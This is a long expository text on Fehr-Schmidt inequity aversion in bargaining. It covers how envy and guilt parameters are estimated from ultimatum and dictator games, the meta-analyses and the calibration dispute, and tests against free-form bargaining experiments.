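Suppose that in an ultimatum game over $100, some responders have α = 1 and refuse anything below $33.33, while the rest are self-interested. The proposer can't tell them apart. Offering $33.33 guarantees the proposer $66.67, while offering a cent brings in nearly $100 if the responder is self-interested. If 20% of responders are envious, the low offer brings in about $80 on average, so the proposer makes it, and a fifth of games end with both players getting nothing. Once more than a third are envious, the safe offer is better and nobody refuses. Refusals are therefore most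 likely when envious responders are too few to be worth satisfying. When there are enough of them, self-interested responders benefit too, because they get $33.33 instead of a cent.

With more rounds, hidden envy can also lead to delay. Kohler (2012), in *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining*, studies a seller who proposes in rounds one and three and a buyer who proposes in round two. The buyer is either self-interested or so envious that it refuses any price above half of the gain. If at least half of all buyers are envious, the seller proposes an equal split at once and the buyer accepts. If fewer are envious, the seller may ask for more, which self-interested buyers accept and envious buyers refuse. In one outcome Kohler describes, the envious buyer then makes a counter-offer that gives the seller nothing. The seller is sure to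 refuse it, but it reveals that the buyer is envious, and in round three, after part of the gain has been lost, the seller offers an equal split.

It is hard to see why the seller should take this counter-offer as proof of envy. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that $90 of the original $100 is left in round two and $81 in round three. A seller who expects to claim the whole $81 would accept nothing less in round two, which leaves the buyer $9. A buyer who instead makes a counter-offer the seller is sure to reject, and then gets an equal split, ends up with $40.50. That is worth as much to a self-interested buyer as to an envious one.

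Delay can occur even when envy is not hidden. In *Relative Concerns and Delays in Bargaining with Private Information*, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2013) assume that each party's patience is private, while everyone knows how much party 1 cares about equality. Party 1 has a smooth penalty that treats being ahead and being behind alike, and party 2 is self-interested. The longest delay consistent with rational behaviour gets shorter as party 1's concern for equality grows. In their example, with annual discount rates between 4% and 32%, it is 50 days when that concern is weak and 32 days when it is ten times as strong. Caring about equality narrows the range of deals that either party could hope for, so there is less to gain by holding out. Concern for equality may therefore cause delay when it is hidden, but shorten delay when it is known and something else is hidden.

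### Seeming more envious than one is

If envy is private, people can exaggerate it. Under Fehr-Schmidt utility, equally placed parties gain nothing from this in the Nash solution, but they do gain when offers alternate. At δ = 0.5, a self-interested party 2 gets $33.33 from a self-interested party 1. If party 2 can convince party 1 that party 2's α is 0.5, it gets $42.86. The first mover gains only about $4.76 from the same pretence. A party's own guilt lowers its share, so it does better to hide it.

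The incentive changes if the concern for equality is symmetric. In Mauleon and Vannetelbosch's model with known patience, a stronger concern in party 1 reduces party 2's share only when party 2 is the stronger bargainer. When party 1 is stronger, the same concern makes party 1 settle for less. A weak party would therefore exaggerate its concern and a strong one would hide it, as with the workers in Gogova and Kragl's wage model.

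Zwick and Mak make a similar point about experiments, where an apparent concern for fairness may be a tactic. Refusals in early rounds are therefore weaker evidence of envy, because a self-interested person might refuse in order to look tough. But someone who refuses money in the last round and won't meet the other party again has nothing left to gain from a reputation. Ochs and Roth's participants refused 45% of last-round offers, which is better evidence of real envy than the larger number of refusals that Güth and Tietz saw in round one.

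### Could envy survive?

Several models test whether people who refuse money would lose out over time to people who don't. In these models, people choose by their preferences, which may include a dislike of inequality, but only their material payoffs determine how common their type becomes. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this method in 1992 and found that people who refuse low offers can outcompete self-interested ones in the ultimatum game if others can see which type they are. Jeong-Yoo Kim and Kyu-Min Lee found in 2023 that inequity aversion spreads in a bargaining game when types are visible, but that this result doesn't hold up when types are uncertain.

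Envy gets a bargainer a larger share only if the other side expects a refusal and makes a better offer to avoid it. The other side doesn't always need to see that a particular bargainer is envious, however. Konrad and Morath (2016) study take-it-or-leave-it offers under incomplete information and find that evolution can favour responders who refuse offers better than their outside option. Proposers may then offer more, but trade breaks down more often than it would between self-interested people.

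Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* drops the assumption that players know anything about each other's type and lets them learn instead. Two players each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of 10. If the demands total 10 or less, each player gets what they demanded; otherwise both get nothing. Each pair plays 50 times. The players begin with random expectations, keep count of what their partner has demanded, and each time make the demand that looks best given that record. Some players care only about their own units. Others lose a quarter of a unit of utility for each unit of inequality in either direction (α = β = 0.25).

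The table shows the average number of units a player earned over 50 games in computer simulations. Equal splits throughout would earn 250.

| Player | Against a self-interested partner | Against an inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 228 | 223 |
| Inequity-averse | 236 | 234 |

The inequity-averse type earns more against either partner, so it takes over whenever higher-earning types grow faster. In another simulation, with populations of 200, it took over in 990 of 1,000 runs.

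It has this advantage for two reasons. First, when a mixed pair settles on an unequal split, which is rare, the inequity-averse player usually gets the larger share (in about 7% of runs, compared with about 2% for the self-interested player), because a player who hates being behind gives way to a high demand only when almost certain that the partner will insist on it. Second, two inequity-averse players settle on a stable pair of demands sooner, after about three games instead of six, and waste less.

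Envy makes players hold out against a high demand, but Torsell's players feel as much guilt as envy, and guilt makes them less inclined to demand 7.5. Guilt probably speeds up agreement between two inequity-averse players and loses them some favourable splits against self-interested ones. The simulations don't separate the effects of envy and guilt, so they don't establish that envy alone would spread. The advantage of inequity-averse players also depends on the size of the demands. If the choices are 4, 5 and 6 units, they earn almost the same as self-interested players.

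A more serious limit is that the players never plan ahead. They respond to what the partner has done and can't hold out for half now to change what the partner expects later. A self-interested player who planned ahead could copy the envious player's behaviour and earn the same money. Evolution would then favour stubbornness, and there would be no particular reason for stubborn players to feel envy.

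## Putting a number on envy

To predict a split, researchers need a value for α, which they have to infer from people's choices. Most start with the ultimatum game, because the responder decides only whether the money offered is worth accepting the gap between the two shares.

### From refusals to α

A Fehr-Schmidt responder refuses any offer below the minimum acceptable share m = α/(1 + 2α). Solving for α gives

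α = m/(1 − 2m).

A responder whose minimum is 10% of the total has an α of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. A minimum of 25% gives 0.5, and a minimum of 40% gives 2.

The denominator shrinks towards zero as m approaches one half, so small errors in m cause increasingly large errors in α. Overstating m by one percentage point raises α by about 0.02 when m is 10%, by 0.04 when it is 25%, and by 0.28 when it is 40%. When m is 45%, α is 4.5, and when m is 49%, α is 24.5. The formula sets no upper limit on α for a responder who accepts nothing below half.

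A single reply gives only a bound on α. Someone who accepts $30 out of $100 has an α of at most 0.75, and someone who refuses it has an α of at least that. To narrow the range, experimenters often use the *strategy method*, in which responders accept or refuse every possible offer before they learn the actual one. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) used it in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* with 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, who had £20 to divide in whole pounds. If a person accepted £5 but refused £4, the researchers assumed indifference at £4.50, which gives an α of 0.41. They dropped 11 people whose answers did not give a single value of α or β, which left 61.

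Eight of the 61 participants accepted nothing below half. Blanco and colleagues gave them an α of 4.5, the lowest value that fits their answers. For everyone else, they assumed indifference halfway between the highest rejected offer and the lowest accepted one. The same rule would have put the eight at £9.50, with an α of 9.5. These eight people account for half of the sample's average α of 1.18, which would have been about 1.8 with the higher value.

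The predicted split is much less sensitive, because it depends on α only through m. Increasing α from 4.5 to 9.5 raises m from 45% to 47.5%. In the $100 example with fallbacks of $40 and zero, lasting envy and equal power, that moves the split by 75 cents.

### Reading guilt from choices

Refusals of low offers can't be used to estimate β, because β applies only when a player is ahead and the responder is behind. The ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5.

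Blanco and colleagues therefore changed the game. The dictator made 21 choices between keeping all £20 and an equal split of £x each, where x ran from 0 to 20. Keeping the money is worth 20 − 20β to the dictator, and the equal split is worth x. At the point of indifference,

β = 1 − x/20.

Someone who keeps the £20 when the alternative is £10 each, but gives it up for £11 each, is indifferent at about £10.50 each and has a β of 0.475. The average switching point was about £11. Six people kept £20 and left the other person nothing even when they could have had £20 each. The researchers set their β to zero, although it may be negative. Two people chose nothing for either person over £20 for themselves, which Fehr and Schmidt had assumed nobody would do.

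### What people offer and refuse

The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* pools 96 results from one-round ultimatum games in 29 countries, all with real money, anonymous players and randomly assigned roles. Average offers ranged from 25% to 57% of the total, with a pooled mean of 42.6% (95% confidence interval 40.9% to 44.3%). An earlier meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues put the average at 40%.

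The average offer, 42.6%, is too high to use as m because most responders accept offers much lower than that. Using it would give an α of about 2.9. Proposers offer more than the responder's minimum because they feel guilty about taking a much larger share, or because they don't know the minimum and want to avoid rejection.

The refusal rate of 16% is low only because proposers avoid the offers that responders dislike. The strategy method shows how responders would react to those offers. In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, 69% of people refused an offer of 20% of the total, 36% refused 30%, and 13% refused 45%.

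These minimums are not quite fixed. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. With experience, responders refused low offers more often and accepted high offers more often. Refusals of low offers should have become rarer if they were mostly beginners' mistakes. Responders were also less likely to accept a given offer after receiving a large one in the previous game. A fixed α can't explain this, since the two payoffs are the same whatever happened before.

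Larger stakes hardly change offers in the ultimatum game. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 13 comparisons between low and high stakes. The high stake was typically ten times the low one, but the pooled difference in the share offered was only 0.02 standard deviations. Oosterbeek and colleagues had found that proposers offer a smaller share of larger sums, but they compared different experiments, whereas Larney and colleagues used only experiments that varied the stakes. In the dictator game, larger stakes reduced gifts slightly.

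Slonim and Roth, and later Andersen and colleagues, found that refusals become rarer at very high stakes. Proposers could therefore offer smaller shares, but a refusal would also cost them more, and Larney and colleagues suggest that this risk keeps their offers up. An α estimated from a £20 game probably overstates envy in a negotiation over a year's income.

Differences between countries are smaller for ultimatum offers than for dictators' gifts. *Social preferences across different populations* estimates that the average ultimatum offer falls from 42.5% in the least economically developed country in the data to 38.3% in the most developed, while the average dictator's gift falls from 36.5% to 20.6%. Development has no significant effect on ultimatum offers once the analysis controls for whether the experiment took place in a laboratory. Generosity towards someone who can't refuse seems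 to vary a good deal from place to place, while the fear of refusal keeps offers at roughly the same level everywhere. This is indirect evidence about envy, since offers depend on what proposers expect responders to refuse.

### The 1999 distribution

Fehr and Schmidt did not estimate α for individuals. They chose a distribution that matched refusals in earlier ultimatum experiments:

| Share of people | α | Minimum acceptable share |
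|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 10% | 4 | 44.4% |

They then inferred β from proposers' offers. A proposer who knows this distribution can safely offer 44.4% and keep 55.6%. An offer of 33.3% leaves 66.7%, but a tenth of responders refuse it, so the proposer gets 60% on average. A proposer without guilt prefers the lower offer. Guilt makes the larger lead less attractive, and at a β of about 0.235 the two offers are equally good. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half. Each offer is therefore consistent with a wide range of β, and Fehr and Schmidt settled on a β of zero for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30%, and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. The averages are 0.85 for α and 0.315 for β.

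If proposers know the distribution, the calibration implies an average offer of 43%, very close to the pooled mean. This match is weak evidence, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the numbers to fit such offers. The calibration also implies that responders refuse only 3% of offers, because only the most envious tenth ever refuse, and only when they face the least guilty 30% of proposers. The observed rate is five times as high. Real proposers evidently don't know the distribution, or don't respond to it as the calculation assumes. In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, the responders' actual minimums made an equal split the best offer for every proposer, guilty or not, but fewer than half of the participants offered it.

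Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked attacked the calibration. Shaked first set out the charges in a 2005 pamphlet, but he and Binmore later dropped two of them, including a supposed error in a proof that Fehr and Schmidt traced to a misprint in the statement of the result. The remaining charge was about Fehr and Schmidt's claim that they had calibrated their model on ultimatum games and then used it successfully in four other kinds of game. Binmore and Shaked denied that they had done this. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental Economics*, used the case to argue that experimental economists should tighten their standards.

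The weak point is the link between α (envy) and β (guilt). Ultimatum games show how many people refuse a given offer and how many make it, but not whether the envious people are also the guilty ones, unless the same people play both roles and the researcher compares their choices. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that envy and guilt go together, and some of their explanations depend on this, including their account of why people who contribute to a group project will also pay to punish those who don't.

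Fehr and Schmidt defended their work in the same issue, as did Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis, whose *Blaming the messenger* (2010) cited a large body of experiments as evidence that people dislike inequality. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims. Eckel and Gintis's evidence is about whether people dislike inequality, not whether the ultimatum data yield this particular distribution. On the general point, Fehr and Charness conclude from a much larger literature that purely self-interested people are a minority.

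### The same people in different games

Blanco and colleagues could check the disputed link because each of their participants made both kinds of choice. Their distribution of α was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but their β values were higher, with 56% of people above 0.5 compared with Fehr and Schmidt's 40%. The correlation between the two parameters was effectively zero (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 people had a β larger than their α. The data therefore supported the assumed distribution of envy, but not the assumptions that envy and guilt go together or that envy is always at least as strong as guilt.

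The participants also played two other games. In a *public-good game*, each person had £10 and could put any part of it into a common fund that paid each player £0.70 for every pound put in. In a *prisoner's dilemma* played in sequence, one person chose whether to cooperate and the other then responded. Both earned £14 if both cooperated and £10 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that person got £7 and the other £17.

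We can use people's values of α and β to predict their choices in these games. If the first mover has cooperated, the second mover can cooperate too, which gives each of them £14, or defect, which gives the second mover £17 and the first mover £7. A second mover is therefore predicted to cooperate if their β is above 0.3. The table compares the predictions with the choices people made. The prediction for first movers assumes that they know how much guilt the others feel about being ahead.

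| Prediction | Number who should | Number who did | Of those who should | Of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers half in the ultimatum game if β > 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contributes nothing to the fund if β < 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Defects after the partner cooperates if β < 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| Cooperates as first mover if α < 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

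In three of the four rows, the totals do not differ significantly from the prediction, but the people whose α or β predicted a choice were not significantly more likely to make it than everyone else. A researcher who had run each game with a different group of people could have compared only the totals, and would have concluded that the model worked. In the fourth row, the reply to a cooperating partner, the predicted total was badly wrong, but people with little guilt were more likely to defect, as the model predicted.

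About a third of the participants did behave consistently across the games. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles and gave at least half of their money to the fund, and eleven did none of these things. But α and β don't measure whatever made them consistent. Blanco and colleagues think that different games bring out different motives, and that the two parameters can imitate the effect of these motives in a group without describing any one member of it. They would trust a calibration only for games in which the same motives matter.

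For bargaining, this suggests taking α from bargaining experiments and using it for groups, because an individual's α from one ultimatum game is a weak guide to that person's other choices. It may also change, since *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024) reports that people can acquire both envy and guilt by learning what someone else prefers.

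### Later estimates

Other researchers have fitted a single α and β to a whole group's choices, allowing for some random error. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt did this for seven two-round bargaining games and found an α of 0.86, with a β of 0.66 for proposers and 0.12 for responders. Blanco and colleagues applied the same method to their four games and got an α of 0.91 and a β of 0.38.

Most such studies rely on students. Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest used a sample representative of the adult Dutch population and a more flexible formula, with terms for the gap and its square. Their 2008 paper found that the penalty for being ahead is nearly linear, while the penalty for being behind grows more slowly as the gap widens. Miettinen and colleagues' lottery experiment pointed the same way. If that is right, any single α is an average that fits some gaps better than others.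 The Dutch study also asked proposers how likely they thought each offer was to succeed. Its model predicted choices much better when it used these stated beliefs than when it assumed that proposers knew the true refusal rates.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. Their method gives more weight to precise estimates and accounts for the possibility that several come from the same study. The pooled α is 0.467, with a 95% interval of 0.302 to 0.642, and the pooled β is 0.331, with an interval of 0.266 to 0.396. An earlier version from the same year, based on only 85 estimates, gave an α of 0.426, so the figure changed little as the evidence grew.

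The pooled α is little more than half of Fehr and Schmidt's average, while the pooled β is almost the same as theirs. The individual estimates vary widely. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 are zero or negative, and the median is only 0.12. A negative α means that people like to see the other party further ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi cannot say with confidence that envy is stronger than guilt.

Much of the variation depends on the task. In Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis, the average α is 0.24 when one person alone decides how to divide money and 0.83 when the other player's actions matter too, as in the ultimatum game. Guilt falls from 0.37 to 0.23. Nunnari and Pozzi attribute the higher α in games to a wish to pay back unkind treatment, since people can refuse an offer for that reason as well as out of envy. The method may also explain part of the difference. In an ultimatum game, someone who would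 accept any offer gets an α of zero even if the true value is negative, while a choice between two divisions can reveal the negative value.

Some results may also be missing. Imprecise studies with negative values of α are rare, and correcting for this lowers the pooled figure to 0.340, with an interval of 0.188 to 0.492 that still excludes zero. Nunnari and Pozzi do not regard the shortage of negative values as compelling evidence of selective publication, because some tasks cannot produce them and some values would be implausible.

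A more recent study, *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), found almost no envy among people whose choices affected someone else. Their mean α was 0.015 and their mean β was 0.256, and 68% of them had more guilt than envy. Its model also gives each person separate weights for self-interest and altruism, so its α is not directly comparable with the other estimates. Other participants had to predict the choices, and they started out expecting a β of about zero. If negotiators make the same mistake, party 2 will underestimate how uncomfortable party 1 is with a lead.

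### The estimates in the $100 example

Suppose again that party 1 has a fallback of $40, party 2 has none, and they have equal power. With lasting envy, the formula for the split gives party 1 $40 + $30 × (1 − m), where m is party 2's minimum acceptable share in an ultimatum game. The table applies this formula to the estimates, leaving guilt aside.

| Estimate | α | Split, lasting envy | Split, envy ends with the talks |
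|---|---|---|---|
| No envy | 0 | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| Individual choices | 0.239 | 65.1/34.9 | 61.9/38.1 |
| Pooled, bottom of the interval | 0.302 | 64.4/35.6 | 60.6/39.4 |
| Pooled, corrected for missing results | 0.340 | 63.9/36.1 | 59.9/40.1 |
| Pooled | 0.467 | 62.8/37.2 | 57.9/42.1 |
| Pooled, top of the interval | 0.642 | 61.6/38.4 | 55.9/44.1 |
| Games | 0.832 | 60.6/39.4 | 54.4/45.6 |

If envy outlasts the talks, the pooled estimate of α moves about $7 from party 1 to party 2. Moving α from one end of its interval to the other changes the split by less than $3. Whether envy outlasts the talks changes it by almost $5, so a better idea of what party 2 feels after a breakdown would improve the prediction more than a more precise α. Using an α from games instead of one from individual choices changes the split by about $4.50, and the α from games is the more natural choice for a negotiation.

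The interval describes the average person, and pairs of bargainers will differ much more. Using the average α also introduces an error. If party 2's α is drawn from Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, the predicted split ranges from 70/30 to 56.7/43.3, and party 1 gets $63.40 on average. Putting the average α of 0.85 into the formula gives $60.60, because a few very envious people raise the average α much more than they raise the average m.

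Guilt makes a larger difference. When β is 0.331, the pooled value, and α is 0.467, the predicted split is 50/50, whether envy and guilt end with the talks or continue afterwards. If they continue, a β of 0.23 is enough to produce an equal split, and the whole interval for β lies above 0.23. Nunnari and Pozzi find lower guilt and higher envy in games, and their values also produce an equal split.

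Some people in party 1's position feel no guilt, so real pairs would not all split equally. If both parties are drawn at random from Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, know each other's preferences and still feel envy and guilt after bargaining breaks down, 61% of pairs should agree on 50/50 and 9% on 70/30. The other 30% should end up in between, and party 1 should get about $54.50 on average.

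## Do free-form bargains follow the prediction?

In free-form bargaining, neither side gains an advantage from moving first or last, so it is natural to assume equal bargaining power. In the experiments below, participants saw both fallbacks and divided money they had not earned. Under these conditions, self-interest and Fehr-Schmidt envy predict different splits only if one party has a better fallback.

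### Equal positions

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, tested Nash's axioms in the laboratory and found that pairs in equal positions mostly split the money equally. Later experiments found the same. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo bargain in pairs over 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. They had five minutes to exchange offers and messages, and either person could quit at any time. When both had the same fallback and the same kind of hens, 86% of pairs in Paris and 93% in Tokyo split the hens equally.

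These results cannot separate self-interest from Fehr-Schmidt envy, or either of them from a simple habit of sharing equally.

Bargaining between people in equal positions is more informative when a third person is present. Schwaninger had two people bargain over money that they could share with a third person who had no say. Self-interested bargainers would keep all the money and split it in two. Some pairs gave the third person a share, and in 94% of those deals the two bargainers kept equal amounts. Even participants who were generous when deciding alone rarely offered to fund the gift entirely from their own share. Fehr-Schmidt utility explained the gifts better than two models in which people compare themselves with the group average, because it includes a separate penalty for having less than the other bargainer. However, a norm of equal treatment between bargainers would produce much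 the same pattern.

### How much a dollar of fallback is worth

With unequal fallbacks, standard theory predicts that a party gets 50 cents more for each dollar added to its own fallback and 50 cents less for each dollar added to the other's. The sizes of these two effects add up to a *combined effect* of 1. This means party 1's share rises by a dollar when its fallback goes up by a dollar and party 2's goes down by a dollar. The surplus does not change, so party 1 gets the extra dollar plus the same part of the surplus.

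Lasting Fehr-Schmidt envy also gives a combined effect of 1 if party 1 ends up ahead (62.5 cents plus 37.5 cents at α = 0.5). But the combined effect is zero on the flat stretch, where envy keeps the split at 50/50, so the average over many pairs depends on how many of them are there.

In a 2013 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich varied fallbacks at random between 5% and 45% of the total. In free-form bargaining, the effect of each party's fallback was about 0.3, for a combined effect of 0.6. They also ran a *demand game*, in which both parties name a share at the same time and get their fallbacks if the two demands add up to more than the total. The combined effect in that game was only 0.4. The weak response persisted in late rounds and when the stakes changed moderately.

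In that experiment, an equal split always left both parties above their fallbacks. This was not always true in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017). Pairs divided £10, and each person's fallback was £0.15 for every string of letters they had correctly turned into numbers beforehand. One person in each pair had an easier version of the task, and in about a quarter of pairs that person's fallback exceeded the £5 from an equal split. Free-form bargainers had two minutes and could send offers but no messages.

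| Larger fallback | Equal splits, free-form | Combined effect, free-form | Equal splits, demand game | Combined effect, demand game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below half of the total | 42% | 0.675 | 54% | 0.254 |
| Above half of the total | 8% | 0.870 | 5% | 0.723 |

The percentages and effects cover only pairs that reached a deal. For free-form bargaining, the 95% interval is 0.47 to 0.88 in the first row and 0.72 to 1.02 in the second, so only the second is consistent with the standard prediction.

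The participants earned their fallbacks but not the £10. Earning the fallbacks seems to have made little difference. *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?* (Feltovich, 2019) compared earned and assigned fallbacks directly, and the earned ones had only a slightly larger effect.

The average split provides a second test, besides the effect of an extra dollar. In the free-form pairs, the average fallbacks were 43% and 26% of the total, and the average deal gave the better-placed person 56%. With those fallbacks, the Nash solution gives that person 58.6% without envy, 54.7% at α = 0.5 and 53.4% at α = 1. The observed 56% implies an α of about 0.25, roughly half of the pooled estimate from other experiments. That estimate is probably a little low, because the model never gives the better-placed person less than 50%, so its average prediction over varied pairs is higher than its prediction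 for the average pair.

### A flat stretch, then a steeper rise?

If bargainers responded equally weakly to fallbacks at every level, the result would be a straight line with a shallow slope, not the flat stretch and steeper rise that lasting envy predicts.

The evidence is against the straight line. In the 2017 experiment, the combined effect in free-form deals was larger when one fallback exceeded half of the total. The difference was statistically significant, but not when the analysis included pairs that failed to agree. Navarro and Veszteg found a stronger contrast. When an equal split of the money left both people at or above their fallbacks, an extra hen of fallback added less than a tenth of a hen to a person's share of the deal. When an equal split would have put one person below their fallback, it added about three tenths.

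The average effects also fit a mixture of pairs. If the 42% of deals at 50/50 did not respond to fallbacks and the rest responded fully, the combined effect would be 0.58, which is within the interval for the observed 0.675.

But these results don't show that envy causes the flat stretch. If people split equally whenever neither would lose by it, the data would also show a weak response followed by a stronger one. The two explanations differ in where the response strengthens. If party 2 has a fallback of 26% and envy of α = 0.5, the split should stay at 50/50 only until party 1's fallback reaches about 36%, and even with extreme envy it should not stay there beyond 42%. A habit of equal sharing could last until 50%. Both experiments compare only cases below and above the point where an equal split leaves somebody with less than their fallback, so they cannot locate the change precisely.

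They also do not show that the later rise is steeper than the standard theory predicts. That would require party 1's own fallback to be worth more than 50 cents per dollar, and the estimates in both experiments are lower.

### Ninety hens against thirty

One of Navarro and Veszteg's twelve bargaining situations is close to the running $100 example. The hens were equally valuable to both people, but party 1's fallback was 90 hens, or 60% of the total, and party 2's was 30. That left a surplus of 30 hens. The table compares several predictions with the 76 deals that pairs reached. The last column gives the average distance between the predicted and actual number of hens for party 1.

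| Prediction | Party 1 / party 2 | Average error (hens) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest (α = 0) | 105 / 45 | 9.9 |
| Lasting envy, α = 0.5 | 101.25 / 48.75 | 8.2 |
| Lasting envy, α = 1 | 100 / 50 | 7.7 |
| Envy ends with the talks, α = 0.5 | 93.75 / 56.25 | 9.7 |
| Envy ends with the talks, α = 1 | 90 / 60 | 11.5 |
| Equal split | 75 / 75 | 20.6 |

Party 1 got 95.6 hens on average. Lasting envy cannot explain this average, because even an extremely envious party 2 would leave party 1 with 97.5. But few pairs agreed on anything close to 95.6. The most common deals were 100/50 (25 pairs), 105/45 (15 pairs) and 75/75 (14 pairs).

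In 16 deals, party 1 accepted less than its fallback. In the other 60, it got 100.8 hens on average, almost exactly what lasting envy predicts for an α between 0.5 and 1. In 41 of those 60 deals, party 1 got less than the 105 hens that self-interest predicts, and it got more in only four.

This is some of the better evidence for the envy formula, but round numbers may explain part of it. In 66 of the 76 deals, party 1 got a multiple of five hens, and 100/50 is also a simple two-to-one split. A pair aiming for 101.25 would probably have settled on 100, but so might a pair that only wanted to give party 1 a bit more than 90.

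In Paris, 10 of 42 deals were equal splits, compared with 4 of 34 in Tokyo. Party 1 got 94.0 hens on average in Paris and 97.7 in Tokyo.

### Accepting less than the fallback

Fourteen people in the role of party 1 agreed to 75 hens, though each could have quit and kept 90. Envy cannot explain this, because party 1 was ahead if the talks failed and equal in the deal. Guilt can, but only if party 1 would still feel it after the talks failed. In that case, keeping 90 hens while the other person gets 30 is worth 90 − 60β to party 1, which is less than 75 if β is above 0.25. If guilt ended with the talks, party 1 would compare 90 with 75 and refuse, however strong its guilt.

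In four other situations in the experiment, an equal split also required someone to give up money. The table groups all five situations by how much of their fallback the better-placed person would lose, and shows how much guilt that person would need to feel for an equal split to be at least as good as a breakdown.

| Part of fallback given up | Guilt needed (β) | Deals with equal money |
|---|---|---|
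| 17% (two situations) | 0.25 and 0.33 | 32% |
| 44% (two situations) | 0.53 | 19% |
| 62% (one situation) | 0.75 | none of 82 |

Equal splits became less common as they required giving up more money. We would expect this if people differ in how guilty they feel, or if they follow a norm of equal sharing but will give up only a limited amount of money for it.

The pooled estimates of envy and guilt from other experiments predict too small a share for party 1 here. With α = 0.467, β = 0.331 and both feelings lasting, the Nash solution gives party 1 only about 87 of the 150 hens, so the typical deal should be worse for party 1 than quitting. But about four fifths of the actual deals gave party 1 at least its fallback. People seem less willing to act on guilt when they have to give up money they could keep.

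Bargaining face to face may matter too. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment that Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published in 1982, in which one person's fallback was about 80% of the total and the other's was close to zero. Many pairs still split the money equally, but they had bargained in person and had to sign the record of their agreement together. In the anonymous 2017 experiment, equal splits made up only 8% of free-form deals when one fallback was above half.

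### Failed deals

The model with lasting envy predicts that two parties who know how envious the other is will always agree, because some deal benefits both. But 20% of free-form pairs in the 2017 experiment failed to agree, as did 14% of Navarro and Veszteg's pairs. The failure rate was 3% in equal positions and 13% to 23% in the five situations where an equal split would have left someone below their fallback.

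In 64% of the failed pairs, the worse-placed person refused to receive less than the other, even after an opening offer that beat their own fallback. Navarro and Veszteg suggest that these people were demonstrating their power to block a deal. The refusals also look like envy, but envy that lasts after the talks fail cannot explain all of them. Suppose the fallbacks are 90 and 30 hens and party 2 refuses 45. Party 2 would be 60 hens behind with or without the deal, and it gets 15 fewer hens by refusing, so no amount of lasting envy makes refusal worthwhile. If envy ends with the talks, party 2 refuses 45 hens whenever α is above 0.25 and 50 whenever α is above 0.4.

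The deals that gave party 1 at least its fallback therefore fit lasting envy better, while the refusals fit envy that ends with the talks. People may experience a breakdown differently. But some refusals were probably tactical. Someone who insists on equality, hoping the other will give in, can run out of time, or the other person can quit.

Insisting on equality often worked. Just over half of the deals that gave the better-placed person less than their fallback began with the worse-placed person proposing equal money and refusing to accept less. A self-interested person could have used the same tactic, so getting an equal split does not show how envious the worse-placed person was.

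### Nash's axioms

Navarro and Veszteg designed their experiment to test the axioms, not envy. Efficiency almost always held, since 99% of deals used all 150 hens. Symmetry held too, apart from a few odd deals in the first round, which they attributed to confusion.

The results also supported the independence axiom. In one situation, a tax took 66% of anything one person earned above the value of 75 hens. The tax made high shares less attractive to that person without changing the value of an equal split, so the Nash solution stayed at 75/75. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which depends on the most each person could get, the taxed person would get 66 hens and the other 84. Of the 86 deals, 80 were equal splits and none matched that rule.

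The deals violated scale invariance. In another situation, both people had a fallback of 30 hens, but party 1's hens laid one egg each and party 2's laid two. If each person cares only about their own money, doubling the value of a hen to party 2 only changes the units, so the Nash solution still gives each person 75 hens. But 59 of the 92 deals gave party 1 100 hens and party 2 50, which gave them equal money. Only 15 pairs split the hens equally.

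This result is stronger evidence against self-interest than against the axiom. For somebody who compares the two payoffs, doubling the other person's eggs widens the gap between them, so it is not a change of units. Fehr-Schmidt utility and the Nash solution together can therefore predict an unequal split of the hens.

To see how far the split moves, let h be the number of hens party 1 gets. Party 1's money is then h and party 2's is 2(150 − h), so each hen that moves to party 1 narrows the gap by three eggs. If h is below 100, party 1 is behind, and its utility is

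h − α(300 − 3h).

Its fallback is 30 against party 2's 60, which is worth 30 − 30α with lasting envy. Setting the two equal gives party 1's minimum acceptable number of hens:

m = (30 + 270α)/(1 + 3α).

Party 2 is ahead in either case and will not accept fewer than its 30 hens, so party 1 can get at most 120. With equal power, the Nash solution is halfway between m and 120, but at most 100. Party 1 therefore gets 75 hens at α = 0, 93 at α = 0.5 and 97.5 at α = 1. When α is about 1.7 or more, both parties get exactly the same amount of money. The pooled estimates of envy and guilt together also predict exactly 100 hens.

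The observed average was 91.9 hens, very close to the prediction for α = 0.5, but only eight of the 92 deals gave party 1 between 85 and 95 hens. Most pairs chose equal money, and a smaller group chose equal hens. Fitting α to the average would therefore give a reasonable value even though few pairs behaved as that value predicts.

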